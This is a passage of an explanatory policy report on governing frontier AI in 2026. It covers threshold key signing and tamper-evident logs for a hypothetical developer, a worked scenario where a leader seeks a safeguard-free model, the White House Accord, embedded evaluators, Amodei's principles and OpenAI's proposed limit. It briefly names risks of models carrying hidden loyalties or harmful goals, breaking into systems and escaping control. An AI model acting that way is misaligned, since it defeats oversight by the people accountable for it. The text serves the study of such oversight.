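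The main objection to a ban is that it works only if every capable country joins. If the United States stopped and China did not, the strongest systems would be in China, and Americans could neither vote out nor sue whoever controlled them. The ban's sponsors want the US to seek international agreements and use export controls, but they can't guarantee that other countries will agree. To address this, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes starting with an agreement between the United States and China and monitoring large collections of AI chips. Inspectors could find a large data centre more easily than they could find a researcher with a new training method.

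A ban needs a strong enforcer too. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the proposed department could order companies to disconnect dangerous systems from the internet or make them inoperative. A president who controlled that department might enforce the ban against everyone except a favoured company, so the department would need outside inspectors.

### How to divide control without copying the weights

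The institution that holds a system need not have sole control of it. Larkfield could keep its model's weights in one enclave while several institutions shared the power to use the model, change it and monitor how others used it. Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends several measures of this kind.

Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could have their own access to the model the executive uses. A legislative committee could use it to examine a proposed emergency law or look for errors in the government's evidence. For these institutions to remain independent, the executive must not be able to read their questions or cut off their access.

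This would weaken protection against theft only slightly. If 100 people from the courts, legislature and opposition parties joined Larkfield's 500 researchers and used the model at the same rate, the enclave would send out as much data as the weights contain in about 96 days instead of 116. The new users could work in the same kind of secure rooms as Larkfield's researchers. They would add some risk of spying, but none of them would need permission to copy or edit the weights.

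For dangerous uses, the enclave could require several independent approvals. Cryptographers can split the key that signs its programs into five pieces so that signing requires at least four of them, in any combination. No official or executive could then start a less restricted version alone.

Outsiders could also inspect the logs. Each entry would include a checksum of the one before, and a court would receive the latest checksum every hour. If someone later altered an old entry, the checksums would no longer match. The court wouldn't need to read the entries unless it had a reason to investigate, so military secrets and the opposition's questions would otherwise stay private. The system would have to create the entries automatically, since a checksum can't reveal a conversation that nobody recorded.

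Finally, Larkfield could publish rules of behaviour that apply to every version of the model, including the government's. One rule might forbid helping anyone to cancel an election or hide information from a court. Outsiders could test the public version against the rules, and evaluators inside the company could test the others. Deciding what is legal in a constitutional crisis would still be difficult, but published rules make it harder for a leader to change the model's instructions secretly.

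### A prime minister asks for a model without safeguards

Suppose hackers cut off electricity to three cities in Larkfield's home country. The prime minister asks Larkfield for a version of its best model with no safeguards, for her own office. The law gives the five pieces of the signing key to her energy minister, Larkfield's security chief, the evaluators embedded in the company, a judge, and a parliamentary committee with an opposition chair. At least four must agree.

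Her office has to state the purpose, the users and the length of time. The log records the request, and copies go to the court and the committee before anyone acts on it.

The security chief looks for the safeguards that are blocking the work. Engineers at the electricity company need to analyse malicious software and write test attacks, and filters block both tasks. They don't need help with biological weapons or tracking politicians. He proposes a version of the model that lifts only the hacking filters. Larkfield can do this without retraining the model, which would need separate approval.

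The evaluators test this version in the enclave. It helps with the malicious software and still refuses to draw up a list of journalists for the police to arrest, so the evaluators agree to sign.

The judge finds that the law allows the government to defend the electricity network but not to attack computers abroad, so she limits the permission to defending the network for 14 days. The committee asks why the prime minister's office should have the model when the engineers are doing the repairs, and approves access for twelve named engineers instead. The energy minister accepts the changes, and all five sign.

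The prime minister gets help restoring electricity to the three cities, but not the model without safeguards that she asked for. If she still wants every safeguard removed, she has to ask parliament to change the published rules in an open vote. That would give her opponents time to ask why restoring electricity requires a model that will help with arrests.

The number of signatures required has a large effect. Suppose each holder of a piece independently approves 90% of good requests and 10% of bad ones. The last column assumes the prime minister controls two of the five.

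| Signatures needed | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved | Bad requests approved if she controls two holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 27% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% | 2.8% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

Requiring all five holders to approve a request blocks nearly every bad one but also many good ones. Requiring three approvals works very well until the leader can appoint two of the holders. The rules for appointing and dismissing holders therefore matter as much as the cryptography. In this example, the prime minister can replace her energy minister at once, so the other four holders should be people she can't dismiss.

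An attack may move faster than five busy people can respond. The holders could agree in advance on a version of the system for defending essential services. Named engineers could start it immediately, and the committee would review its use the next day. This exception should never include the power to remove every safeguard, because that would give each leader a reason to declare an emergency.

The prime minister could still send soldiers to the data centre. They might force staff to hand over access or eventually extract the weights from the chips. The key holders can't stop the soldiers, but they can refuse to sign and warn the public, which may give other institutions time to act.

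### The White House Accord

No government or company has adopted an arrangement this extensive. The most prominent agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026.

The one-page accord calls for each company to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to prevent them from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and a board committee receives both findings. ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* reports that the document leaves open whether some of these duties should later become law.

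The outside audits could help, especially if auditors can see unreleased models. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Larkfield could choose a lenient auditor, and a board committee that disliked the findings could ignore them without breaking any law. All four layers also concern the companies' conduct, so they wouldn't help a court or parliament restrain a president who misused a model.

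Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but that it imposes no new regulatory requirements.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access similar to an employee's but doesn't answer to its managers. Amodei compares this to bank supervision, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026). Bank supervisors sometimes work inside large banks, where they can see how staff make decisions instead of relying on the banks' reports.

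An evaluator who receives a finished model for a month can only test its behaviour. An evaluator embedded in the company could see that the chief executive had ordered a late change to the training data, or that the published report left out concerns raised by staff. Embedded evaluators are therefore especially useful against secret loyalties and the misuse of models that a company never releases.

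Anthropic already works with evaluators who have access inside the company, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's commitment, the news agency ANI reported. These pledges are voluntary. A company that can choose its evaluators, end their contracts and decide what they may publish can also stop them from informing the public. A regulator could make evaluators more independent by appointing them and guaranteeing them a way to report to a legislature.

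A company's promise could become enforceable if the company put it in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to follow. But the company could usually avoid being bound by leaving the promise out or by revising the framework later.

### Amodei's principles for law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough, because one company that abandons them can endanger the public. He proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier of AI development, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out:

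- Developers assess risks before they start training a new model, use it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or an approved outside body tests and audits models. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable, under a clear procedure.
- Independent evaluators get access similar to employees' access.
- A much more capable new model waits 60 to 90 days before it helps to improve its successors, and the regulator can extend the wait.
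- Models that reach certain levels of ability must meet matching safety and security standards, or regulators can block them.

States could set stricter rules in many areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they caused through carelessness, even if they complied with the law. thezvi, who regards even Anthropic's own standards as "woefully inadequate", notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents the principles as a minimum.

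The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. The effect of the wait depends on how fast that process already is. The table shows how many generations of models Larkfield could build in a year if each one had to help build the next.

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
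|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

At a pace like today's, the wait would cause a moderate delay, but it would prevent most of a sudden acceleration. Researchers would also get two or three months to look for harmful goals or hidden loyalties before a model could pass them on. Larkfield could reduce the wait's effect by continuing its research with the previous model. A regulator would need access to internal logs to know which model had done the work.

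Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, during which a new model may still work on security and safety once the company has cleared it for internal use. This is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to impose. The shorter wait is understandable because Anthropic's rivals don't wait at all, and it illustrates why he wants one rule for everyone.

The principles would give the government considerable power over developers but do less to restrain the government. A president could threaten to block Larkfield's next model unless the company supplied an unrestricted version of the current one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei tries to limit this danger by letting the government block a release only over four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and by adding protection against political favouritism.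 He also wants autonomous weapons to respond to court orders and legislation. The five principles would be safer if the same law included those limits.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, which falls between unrestricted development and a ban. The proposal would set an adjustable limit on how much smarter than people AI systems may become, and require developers to meet shared safety standards before they pass each new threshold.

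OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as someone choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Perplexity is easy to measure, and companies can compare scores if they use the same text and divide it up the same way. But it doesn't directly show whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems, and later training can make a model much better at such tasks without improving its perplexity. OpenAI therefore wants to combine it with other tests, and would make the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor the model.

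The company calls for every leading developer to make the same commitment, but it doesn't name anyone who would enforce the limit.

### What could become binding

None of these new measures is legally binding yet. The accord and the companies' pledges are voluntary, Amodei's and OpenAI's plans are proposals, and both bills to ban superintelligence remain in committee.

A draft Senate bill would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Representative Lori Trahan was reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosures and audits of recursive self-improvement (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would override only weaker state laws. Other proposals would require continuous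 independent evaluation or a way to shut systems down after a breach, but lawmakers haven't agreed on the main elements (Associated Press, 2026, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*).

Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has resisted rules that could slow the industry, and one of his executive orders rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even with every Democrat in favour, supporters would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.
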